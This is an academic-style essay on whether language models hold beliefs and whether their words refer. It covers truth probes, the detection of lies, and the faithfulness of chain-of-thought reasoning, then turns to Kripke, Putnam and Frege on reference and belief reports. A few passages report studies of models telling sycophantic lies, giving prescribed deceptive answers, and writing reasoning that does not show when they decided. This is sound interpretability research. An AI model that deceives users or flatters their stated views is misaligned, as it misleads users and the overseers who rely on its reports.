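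Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's beliefs work across subjects. A model could represent the truth of sentences about cities along one direction and the truth of sentences about plants along another. Each representation might be accurate, coherent and used by the model within its subject, but a probe trained on cities would be useless for plants. This is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief itself, since a model that stored its beliefs differently for each subject would still have them. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, because researchers want to read beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers.

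The use criterion requires the representation to guide what the model writes. In one of their examples, a user wants to save money and can buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. A researcher pushes the model's activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", it was using the representation. If its advice never changes under this or any similar intervention, the representation fails the criterion, even if a probe can read it perfectly on every subject.

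None of the four criteria requires a belief to last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require stability over time. They think some stability within a conversation may be a reasonable demand, but they hesitate to require any across changes to the weights. A model could therefore meet all four criteria both before and after retraining, even if its beliefs changed.

### The early probes and the word "not"

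The criteria grew out of the failure of two early probing methods. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, which first appeared in 2023, the same two philosophers rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta.

In the first method, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on labelled sentences about some subjects, such as animals, chemical elements and companies, and tested it on another subject to check that it had found truth in general. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes, which classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly on this test, depending on the layer. But the original sentences contained almost no negations. On sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They then trained new probes, adding the original, affirmative versions of the test sentences and 550 negated sentences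 about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

The second method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It takes pairs made of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to minimise the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises probabilities for the pair that don't add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards 0, so that the probe can't satisfy the first by always outputting 0.5. In the reconstruction, the probes satisfied both terms but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In the last layer, they assigned an average probability of 0.97 to affirmative sentences and 0.04 to negated ones. They had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had rescaled the activations to hide it.

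More varied sentences would probably fix the trouble with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a deeper problem would remain. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and on those sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe trained to match the labels may detect any of these properties instead of truth. For example, one sentence labelled true was "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch". Many people believe this, but it is not clearly true, so a probe for common belief would score better on it than a probe for truth.

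Dropping the labels doesn't help, because many properties obey the same rules of probability as truth. For any property P, a sentence either is true and has P, or is false or lacks P, so the probabilities of these two cases add up to 1. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes the first part of the test, just as "true" does.

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not report what the model believes. In one analogy, someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what the uncle believes. He buys shares according to his own view, so a test of whether he uses the forecasts would show that they are not his beliefs.

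### Where probes stand now

Poulis and colleagues found that the failure on negation depends on the layer. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but in the middle layers they handled negation well. The early layers may register whether "Paris" and "Australia" go together before the model has processed "not". This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's older result, because they used late layers.

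Probes can still fail on harder sentences. A probe trained on statements about which of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements that required counting through a list of five. A probe trained directly on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for it. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. The models tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

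Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly studied a 70-billion-parameter model and found more uniformity. Probes trained on one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) generally worked on the other four. This uniformity makes it harder to interpret the state as belief, since a state that marks "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and a fact about boiling water in the same way may be closer to "correct in context" than to "believed".

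The probes detected sycophantic lies barely better than chance, at about 0.55. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its first answer for the user's, whether or not the first answer was correct. Training one probe on every kind of example at once solved the detection problem, so a general truth direction does exist in the activations.

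However, the model may not use that direction as it would use a belief. Ying and colleagues altered a smaller model's activations along different truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased its preference for correct answers, but the general direction slightly reduced it. This is weak evidence, because the effects were small and seldom changed an answer, and the general direction was partly based on the sycophancy examples. It is still an example of a representation that meets the uniformity criterion well but does poorly on use.

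Another problem for lie probes is that the truth and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same whenever the model has been told to be honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on such cases can score near zero as a truth detector when the model has to deceive someone about a yes-or-no matter. The probe is tracking the prescribed answer, which is now the false one. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases scored a perfect 1.000 at the final layer. The paper claims only that truth can be decoded there, not that the model believes it.

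### Predicting behaviour from one hidden number

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that researchers could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder tested this by checking whether a single number for each case, read as the model's degree of belief, was enough to predict the model's answers to many different questions about that case.

The study used 500 cases in each of three areas. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf was a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case it answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was a plain question, and the other twelve presented four equivalent choices, each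 as a probability threshold, as a bet, and as a pair of penalties for the two possible mistakes.

For example, one bet gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The bet is worth accepting if the probability of disease is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. A model that puts the risk at 15% should accept it, because it is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points on average. The model should also screen the patient if told to screen anyone whose risk is above 10%, or if told that missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless test.

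The statistical model behind the study is simple. If z is the hidden degree of belief and a is a yes-or-no decision,

log-odds(a = yes) = α + β × log-odds(z), with β > 0

The values of α and β differ between prompts, but z is the same for all 16. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, the test would be uninformative, because a single number can encode any pattern of answers if the decoding rule is complicated enough.

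After fitting the rule on some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three probability reports in new cases and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for the weaker models.

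The predictions for the strongest models stayed accurate even when the researchers fitted the rule on two areas and applied it to the third. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. Asking for a probability was therefore a good way to measure the hidden number, though the prompts gave the models no particular reason to misreport it. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently.

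This is the best evidence so far that an interpretationist can attribute degrees of belief to a language model and get useful predictions from them. It is also evidence that the model has some of the dispositions on Schwitzgebel's list. Unlike the accuracy test for probes, this test doesn't require the beliefs to be true. A model that overestimated every patient's risk could pass as long as its decisions matched its estimates.

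Smolin and Wilder don't claim that interpretationism is correct or that belief needs no particular internal state. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. They tested only single decisions, not longer tasks.

Breadth is an important part of the evidence, and the study covered only three areas. A hospital's risk formula, connected to a script that compares its output with each threshold, would pass the kidney test almost perfectly, but it could not also play Werewolf and forecast experiments. The prompts also supplied the facts of each case, so the study is mostly about conclusions that a model reaches on the spot. Ines can learn less from it about what her model retained from Tarn's manual.

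### Beliefs and written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether that text shows when a model has settled on an answer. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B and compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through the reasoning. In the first, a probe predicted the answer from the model's activations up to that point. In the second, called "forced answering", the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model choose. In the third, another language model read the text so far and judged whether the first model had settled on an answer.

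On easier questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, long before the reader could tell. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer as soon as the question ended, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1, so the written reasoning seems to have helped produce the answers.

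Some of the model's changes of mind were also genuine. In one answer, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the option that fits Python 2, then noted that the question was about Python 3 and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction moved with it. In its answers to the easier questions, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking together made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. The difference is clear, but the paper's abstract overstates it with the claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in answers where the probe shows large shifts. The timing of these moments also did not reliably match shifts in the probe.

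Boppana and colleagues call what the probe reads a belief, but they trained it to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong. What it reads is therefore evidence of an active commitment to an answer, not of a mark for truth. A sceptic can object that an answer may be predictable before the model has reached it, just as a friend may know what you will order before you open the menu. Forced answering partly meets this objection by showing that the model was already disposed to give that answer if interrupted. A dispositionalist can count this as evidence of belief, while a representationalist would also want to change the activations and see whether the final answer changed. On either view, Ines can't conclude that her model is undecided because it writes that it must consider whether Tarn encrypts its backups.

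### What a good result leaves open

Suppose a probe meets all four criteria for sentences about backup software, and the model's stated confidence in Tarn's encryption predicts its recommendations. Someone who thinks belief requires conscious experience can accept these results and still deny that the model believes anything, because none of the tests measures experience. The results also don't refute the argument drawn from Helton's work, since the Python example shows revision within one answer, not a change in the weights.

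Even if the model has a belief, these tests can show only that it accepts the sentence "Tarn encrypts its backups", not which program, if any, the sentence is about. The activations could be identical in all three variants of the Tarn example, and the probe would then give the same number in each.

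## What the words of a language model refer to

A report of what a model believes can be right only if the model's states are about something, so something must connect the word "Tarn" in its output to one program rather than another. Philosophers first studied this problem in human speakers, and most arguments about models start from two of their examples.

### Chains of use and Twin Earth

A speaker can use a name to refer to someone even when the information the speaker associates with the name fits someone else. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, show this with a case modelled on one of Saul Kripke's. Luke first hears of the mathematician Peano in a one-sentence article, which wrongly states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved it. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though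 the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If a name stood for whatever fits the speaker's information, as versions of a view going back to Frege and Bertrand Russell hold, Luke would be talking about Gödel and his text would be true.

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* separates Kripke's alternative into two parts. First, somebody fixes the reference of the name, either by giving it to a thing in front of them or by stipulating that it stands for whatever fits a description. Then speakers pass the name on. For example, parents name a baby and mention him to friends, who mention him to others. Eventually a stranger who overhears the name in a market can use it to talk about him while knowing almost nothing about him. A new speaker joins the chain by hearing the name from someone already on it and intending to use it with the same reference. Someone who hears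 "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't join the chain, because they don't intend to keep the same reference.

Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about words for kinds of thing. He imagined a Twin Earth that matches Earth in every respect people can observe without chemistry, which nobody on either planet yet knows. Its inhabitants speak what sounds like English, and what they call "water" looks and tastes like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Speakers on the two planets can have all the same beliefs about what they call water, but their words stand for different liquids because each community has used the word for the liquid around it. Putnam also noticed how much speakers rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if he points at an elm and calls it a beech.

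On these externalist views, two speakers can be alike internally and still refer to different things. The three variants of the Tarn example apply this idea to a language model. If Kripke's account applies to models, "Tarn" in the model's answers refers to old Tarn in variant two, because the model's training text leads back to that program.

### Reference inherited from the training text

People who doubt that it applies usually argue that a model receives only strings of characters, and the way characters are arranged doesn't settle what they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare a model to an octopus that eavesdrops on people's conversations and learns to imitate their use of "coconut" without ever having been on land.

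Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories. If ants in the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they haven't said anything about Peano. Luke does say something about Peano, although he knows almost nothing about him, because his use of the name goes back to Peano through other speakers. If a model learned the name from the same article, its use of the name would have the same history.

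Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, and that conversing in ordinary ways counts in a model's favour. Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. When he writes about Peano, most people would accept that he means Peano. This is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a human being who asks to be let out, and nobody doubts that he has intentions. They accept that a speaker may need at least a slight, unspoken intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can have one.

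Koch tries to close this gap while assuming that models have no mental states. He argues that once people have learned a name, they seldom think about using it as others do, and it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. But when they first learn the name, something has to ensure that they will use it as earlier speakers did. In people, an intention does this. Koch thinks a model's design does it instead, because training makes the model use words as the writers of its training text did.

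His conclusion covers proper names and what he calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is relevantly like certain real samples. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples that people call water. He also counts "gold", "tiger" and "electron" as paradigm terms, along with words for social kinds such as "money" and "point guard". His conclusion clearly covers "Tarn" but may not cover "encrypts", and a model can believe that Tarn encrypts its backups only if both words refer.

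Koch's weakest premise is that training preserves reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects it, arguing that training uses text only as data about which words follow which. A researcher who counts how often "and" occurs in Kant and A. J. Ayer ignores what they meant, and the essay treats training as a very elaborate version of such a count. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is poor evidence, but the point about word prediction is correct without it.

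However, a process can preserve a word's reference without being sensitive to it. Lederman and Mahowald give an example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, in which the wind blows a page of a Shakespeare biography into a faulty photocopier. The name on the copies still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy it and the machine responds only to ink. They add that a meaningful sentence takes more than meaningful words. If a program that draws words at random from a library happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is a fluke and has no meaning, even though each word does. A language model's sentences are not flukes in this way. The model produces intelligible text because it learned from intelligible text, and it would produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

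A model's use of a word draws on thousands of earlier uses, unlike a photocopy, which has a single original. Some people who write "Tarn" mean a river in France. In an answer about backups, the context rules out the river, but it would be less help to a model that had read about both the old and new programs called Tarn. Koch considers an account from Gareth Evans that might decide such cases. For Evans, a name stands for the main causal source of the information that a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that a model's "information" could be its data about the words that surround the name. "Tarn" would then stand for whichever program was the source of most of that data.

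### Whether history is enough

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, thinks a word's history explains less than Mandelkern and Linzen suppose. He starts from the idea that an explanation shows why one thing is the case *instead of* another. Suppose John has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, while José and Maryan do not, and only John had untreated syphilis. This difference helps explain why he has paresis and they do not, even though most untreated cases never lead to it. In the same way, history can explain why "water" stands for H₂O instead of XYZ, since there was no XYZ around when people on Earth used the word.

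But history doesn't explain why "water" stands for H₂O instead of oxygen. Wherever people have used the word in the presence of H₂O, oxygen has also been present, so any causal line from the word to one also leads to the other. Ostertag considers whether chemists' usage could settle the matter and finds that it varies. Chemists will accept normal variation in isotopes when they ask for a warm water bath, but not when they are running an experiment sensitive to isotopes. The same problem arises with Tarn, because a history that leads back to it also leads back to its installer and to the compression code inside it.

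This is a strong objection to the view that history alone fixes reference, though Ostertag acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen never explicitly endorse that view. It is a weaker objection to the idea that models inherit reference. Something, perhaps the intentions of early speakers, made "water" stand for the liquid and not for one of its ingredients long before any model processed the word. A child who learns "water" from her parents doesn't have to settle again what it refers to, and it isn't obvious why a model should. A stronger objection to inheritance is Ostertag's point that Kripke requires every new speaker to *intend* to preserve the reference. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't need them, but he doubts that either is true.

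Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalist approach to meaning in general. They are internalists, who think of words as instructions to a speaker's own cognitive systems. They point out that externalists rely on names and words for natural kinds, which are a small part of any vocabulary. The history of "democracy" or "love" does not lead back to an object, and "here" makes sense only if the speaker is somewhere. They also hold that people, not words, refer to things. The ants' trail and Luke's message consist of the same marks, and on their view the two cases differ in what goes on in the reader's mind.

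The point about "here" seems right, but it does not affect "Tarn", which is the kind of word externalists discuss. Baggio and Murphy's weakest premise is that models cannot form communicative intentions, which they treat as obvious. They also acknowledge that if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, as their position implies, it is hard to say that anything in the biography is false. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* Peano without referring to him, because it has the same subject matter as it would if a human had written it.

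This works well for Peano but not for variant two of the Tarn example. A person who learned the name before the sale would be writing about old Tarn, and a person who learned it afterwards would probably be writing about new Tarn. To decide which of them to compare the model with, we have to look at the model's history and find out where it got the word.

### Whether words need intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's output has no literal meaning. They reason that words need suitable intentions behind them to have a meaning on a particular occasion, and that models have no such intentions.

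To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she has still said something false, and that only her intention can explain why. They argue more generally that marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and can be interpreted in infinitely many ways, so speakers' attitudes have to determine which interpretation is correct. They add that these attitudes need not be conscious, and they define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour.

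Sita's case shows that an intention can select one of the meanings a word already has, but not that whatever produces the word needs an intention of its own. The photocopied page is meaningful because of what the biographer intended, and a model's words might be meaningful because of what the writers of its training text intended. The premise is plausible only if the intention can be someone else's, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

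The second premise depends on claims about how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that the software that divides text into tokens picks out frequent strings of characters, which often don't match units of meaning, and that training rewards only predicting tokens. They also claim that "bat" has the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the vector entering the first layer. Later layers add information from the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues on an older model called BERT, whose vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses.

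A model that distinguishes two senses of "bat" doesn't necessarily intend either of them. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require fairly little for an implicit intention, and whether a model meets their requirements is partly an empirical question. Experiments in which changing a model's activations changes its output are evidence that it has at least some of the required connections.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that a model lacks intentions and appeals to its designers' intentions instead. In its example, a father and son who are both named Samuel share an e-mail account. If their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although no employee has either man in mind. Similarly, what a thermostat displays is true or false because its makers designed it to show the temperature. On this view, a model's sentences are true or false because its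 developers designed it to give true and relevant answers.

Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one to make a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text. The proposal also mostly fails to settle what words refer to. The bank has a form that links each account to a particular Samuel, but the model's developers may never have heard of Tarn. Their general wish for useful answers might even favour new Tarn in variant two, since users now ask about that program, whereas the training text leads back to old Tarn.

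### Meaning from relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill propose that a concept's meaning consists of its relations to the system's other concepts. As Lederman and Mahowald summarise the view, a model can therefore produce meaningful words without perceiving the things those words stand for. The model in the example connects "Tarn" with backups, encryption, medical records and what a thief could read on a stolen drive. The *conceptual role* of "Tarn" is its place in this network of connections.

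A theory of this kind suits language models well, because researchers can study the connections between words through a model's answers and activations, without tracing where its training text came from. Mandelkern and Linzen, who are externalists, also expect models to be good at inference, because models learn from these connections.

However, "Tarn" has the same conceptual role in all three variants, just as "water" has the same role on Earth and Twin Earth. So if meaning includes what a word stands for, conceptual role can't be all there is to meaning. A defender of the conceptual role view can reply that reference is a separate matter, and that role explains most of what people use meaning to explain. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help Ines decide which program the model has a belief about.

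It is also unclear which connections belong to a word's meaning. If all do, a model that learns that Tarn's price has risen has changed what it means by "Tarn", and it is doubtful that any two systems mean the same thing by the word. If only some do, the theory has to specify which. "Tarn is a backup program" seems more likely to be part of the meaning than "Tarn costs forty dollars a year", but a model learns both in the same way during training.

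### Names that a model invents

A model can inherit a word's reference only if someone has already used the word to refer. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if GPT-4 did invent it, nothing in its training text uses the name for him.

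They think a second case is clearer. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe it. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so nobody can have named them before. Coding agents often do the same, for example when they write a script, name it and use that name for the rest of the session.

On the standard theory, introducing a name takes an intention to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might supply the intention:

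- The people who rate a model's answers during training might do so, but models that never had such ratings can probably perform the task too.
- The model's creators might, but this leads back to the problem of the two teams.
- The user who wrote the request might. But a program that generates prompts at random could produce the same request by chance, and the model's reply would seem just as meaningful.
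- A reader might, by interpreting the text. But suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the next day's weather from the croak, and the frog would still not have used a word.

The simplest remaining explanation is that the model itself has the intention. Interpretationists can readily accept this, since they attribute intentions to a system when doing so explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count invented names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also have some sympathy with the alternative view that a model's ordinary words refer but its invented names do not.

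The weakest part of the argument is the judgement that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him. One could test the judgement by restarting the model several times from the end of its description and asking each time whom it had meant. If it named different people, nothing in the model had determined which of them the name referred to. If it always named Robespierre, the case for an intention would be stronger, though the description alone might be enough to produce that answer.

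Koch offers a way to resist the conclusion. He allows that a model without mental states could introduce a name by giving a description, and that its users could then start using the name. But a description fixes a name's reference only if somebody stipulates that it does, and it isn't clear how a system with no intentions could stipulate this. Without the stipulation, the description is just a claim about whoever already has the name. The picture is harder to explain away than Marion Starlight, because its parts are on the screen and it is easy to check whether the model uses each name consistently.

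### Wide and narrow content

*Wide content* depends on a system's environment as well as its internal states, while *narrow content* depends only on its internal states. Chalmers, who wants to infer a system's propositional attitudes from its workings, says an interpreter can accommodate externalism by adding facts about the environment, using only narrow content, or combining the two approaches.

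An interpreter who adds environmental facts would want to know where the model's training text came from and which program its writers had in mind. If models inherit reference, the interpreter could conclude that the model's belief is about old Tarn in variant two and that there is no program for it to be about in variant three. In variant one, the belief is about the only Tarn there is. This approach gives the kind of answer people usually want from a belief report. But the interpreter would need records of the training text, which may no longer exist, and would have to take a side in the dispute about inheritance. Studying the weights could not replace those records, because the weights are the same in every variant.

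An interpreter who uses only narrow content would attribute the same belief in all three variants, roughly that the program people call "Tarn", the one with a manual like this, encrypts its backups. This belief is enough to predict what the model will tell a clinic, and in principle the interpreter could work it out from the model alone. The wording is approximate, though, because the model may have no thought about manuals or about what people call things. Narrow content also has no truth value until somebody specifies the surroundings. The thought that Earth and Twin Earth speakers share when they say "Water is H₂O" is true on Earth and false on Twin Earth.

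Under the mixed approach, an interpreter could use narrow content to explain the model's behaviour and wide content to determine what its beliefs are about and whether they are true. Ines needs both in variant two. The narrow content explains why the model gives the same advice before and after the sale. The wide content is about old Tarn, so the advice no longer concerns the program a clinic will get if it buys "Tarn".

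## How the words in a that-clause fix what is reported

In variant one of the Tarn example, "Tarn" names the same program throughout, so the name's history causes no trouble for Ines's report. It is still not obvious what has to hold of the model for "The model believes that Tarn encrypts its backups" to be true. Philosophers have proposed several rules for working out the truth value of a belief report, and the rules disagree when one thing has two names. (Names that change their reference or refer to nothing add problems of their own.)

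### Frege's puzzle

Consider Lois Lane again, before she learns who Superman is:

(1) Lois believes that Superman is strong.

(2) Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong.

Outside belief reports, swapping the names doesn't change whether a sentence is true. If "Superman is strong" is true, so is "Clark Kent is strong", because both sentences attribute the same property to the same man. If a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, (1) and (2) should also be either both true or both false, yet (1) seems true and (2) seems false.

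The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two arguments for trusting this impression, and both infer what people believe from the sentences they accept. By the principle Saul Kripke named *disquotation*, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it says. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". If the names were interchangeable in reports, she would believe that a man is strong and also believe that the same man isn't, which looks irrational. But Lois isn't irrational, because no amount of reflection would reveal her mistake.

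The second argument uses the converse principle, that someone who competently and sincerely rejects a sentence does not believe what it says. Lois rejects "Clark Kent is strong", so (2) is false, and anyone who derives it from (1) by swapping the names is wrong about what she believes.

### Frege's rule and the quantification argument

On Frege's theory, "S believes that a is F" is true if and only if S believes the thought made up of the sense of "a" and the sense of "F". So (1) can be true while (2) is false. The law that two names for one thing are interchangeable still holds, because under oblique reference the names in (1) and (2) stand for different senses.

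The rule works less well when the reporter's words aren't meant to show how the subject thinks. If Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", his "I" doesn't show how Alice thinks of him. Many people may also share a belief about Bob Smith although each thinks of him differently. A Fregean can relax the rule so that the subject's sense need only be suitably related to the reporter's. The relation must then require more than the same referent but less than the same sense, and it is hard to find one that fits.

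In *An Argument against Fregean That-Clause Semantics*, Pautz (2008) develops another objection, due to Stephen Schiffer. If Ralph met Anna, then there is someone Ralph met, and Anna is an example. In general, if a sentence containing a name is true, then the rest of the sentence is true of something, and the name's referent is an example. Suppose the sentence is "Ralph believes that Hesperus is a planet", where Hesperus is the evening star, Venus. For Frege, "Hesperus" stands for a sense here. It should follow that there is something Ralph believes to be a planet, and that this thing is a sense, but the thing he believes to be a planet is Venus.

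Fregeans can borrow a reply from David Kaplan's work. They can read "There is something such that Ralph believes that it is a planet" as follows:

Some concept C picks out some object x, and Ralph believes the thought made up of C and the concept of a planet.

This correctly makes Venus the example. Pautz accepts that the reply gives the right truth values, but objects that it breaks the general rule about names without explaining why. Saying that "Hesperus" stands for different things in different contexts is not enough, because "the bank" does too, yet "Ralph deposited some money into the bank" always implies that there is something he deposited it into.

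This is awkward for Frege, because oblique reference was attractive mainly for letting ordinary logic apply inside belief reports. However, the argument doesn't affect theories that keep his notion of sense and drop the shift in reference. In "Giorgione was so called because of his size", the name stands for the painter as usual. But replacing it with his other name, "Barbarelli", makes the sentence false, because "so called" depends on which name comes before it. "Believes" could depend on a name's sense in a similar way.

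### Russellian theories: only the referent counts

Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames defend a view inspired by Bertrand Russell. On their rule, "S believes that a is F" is true if and only if S accepts, under at least one way of thinking, the proposition consisting of a's referent and the property F. Since Superman is Clark Kent, (1) and (2) report belief in the same proposition. Lois accepts it when she thinks of him as Superman, so both reports are true.

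Russellians answer the charge of irrationality by separating what Lois believes from how she believes it. On their view, someone is irrational only if they believe a proposition and its negation in the same way. Russellians also reject the converse of disquotation. Lois's refusal to accept "Clark Kent is strong" shows only that she doesn't accept the proposition under at least one way of thinking of it.

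Most Russellians explain why (2) seems false by appealing to what a true sentence can suggest. "John is sober today" is true of a man who never drinks, but it suggests that he isn't sober on other days. Similarly, they say, (2) is true but suggests that Lois would accept the sentence "Clark Kent is strong".

McKinsey (1999), in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*, gives an example that fits the Russellian rule well. A hotel clerk sees Larry, a scruffy philosopher, waiting to check in and shouts to a guard to get the bum out. A friend remarks, "The desk clerk believes that Larry is a street person." The remark is true even though the clerk doesn't know that the man is called Larry. McKinsey thinks that in most reports containing names, as in this one, the name identifies whom the belief is about but not how the believer thinks of that person.

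But such examples also undermine the Russellians' explanation of (2). The remark about Larry doesn't suggest that the clerk would accept "Larry is a street person", so it is unclear why (2) should suggest that Lois would accept "Clark Kent is strong". In McKinsey's example from Jonathan Berg, someone admiring Superman's disguise says that "even that clever Lois Lane believes that Superman is a reporter", and nobody objects that Lois would never put it that way. McKinsey concludes that people reject sentences like (2) when they take them to describe Lois's own way of thinking. The Russellian theory says no such sentence can have that reading, so if the theory is right, competent speakers constantly misread their own language.

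Schiffer raises a related difficulty about the people who make the reports. Readers of the comics know that Superman is Clark Kent, but they believe that Lois believes that Superman is strong, and that she does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. On the Russellian view, they therefore believe a proposition and its negation. Lois could be excused for contradictory beliefs because she doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, but the readers don't have that excuse.

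Belief reports also help people predict what others will do. If Lois needs some heavy boxes moved and Clark Kent is nearby, a listener who heard (2) would expect her to ask him, but she won't. A Russellian can say that the listener was relying on what the report suggests rather than its literal meaning. That may be right, but then the part of the report that helps people predict behaviour doesn't affect whether the report is true.

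### Hidden parameters: silent reference to a way of thinking

Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, agree with Russellians that (1) and (2) concern a single proposition, but they make (2) false. For them, beliefs are concrete things in a particular mind, like headaches, and they contain *notions*, the parts that stand for individuals. Lois has two notions of one man. For a report with one name, their rule is that "S believes that p" is true if and only if

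∃b [B(S, b, t) ∧ Content(b, t) = p ∧ Responsible(n, r, b)]

In words, S has a belief b at time t, the content of b is p, and n is the notion in b that supplies the individual for role r in p (here, the one who is strong). The speaker is talking about n, although no word in the report stands for it.

Crimmins and Perry point out that people leave things out in this way all the time. "It's raining" is true or false only of some place, which the sentence doesn't name. The words can still help a listener work out what was left out. Suppose two people on the phone both know that it is morning in Palo Alto and evening in London. "It's exactly 11 a.m." is then about Palo Alto and "It's exactly 8 p.m." is about London, though neither sentence names a city. In the same way, "Superman" in (1) directs the listener to one of Lois's notions and "Clark Kent" in (2) to the other.

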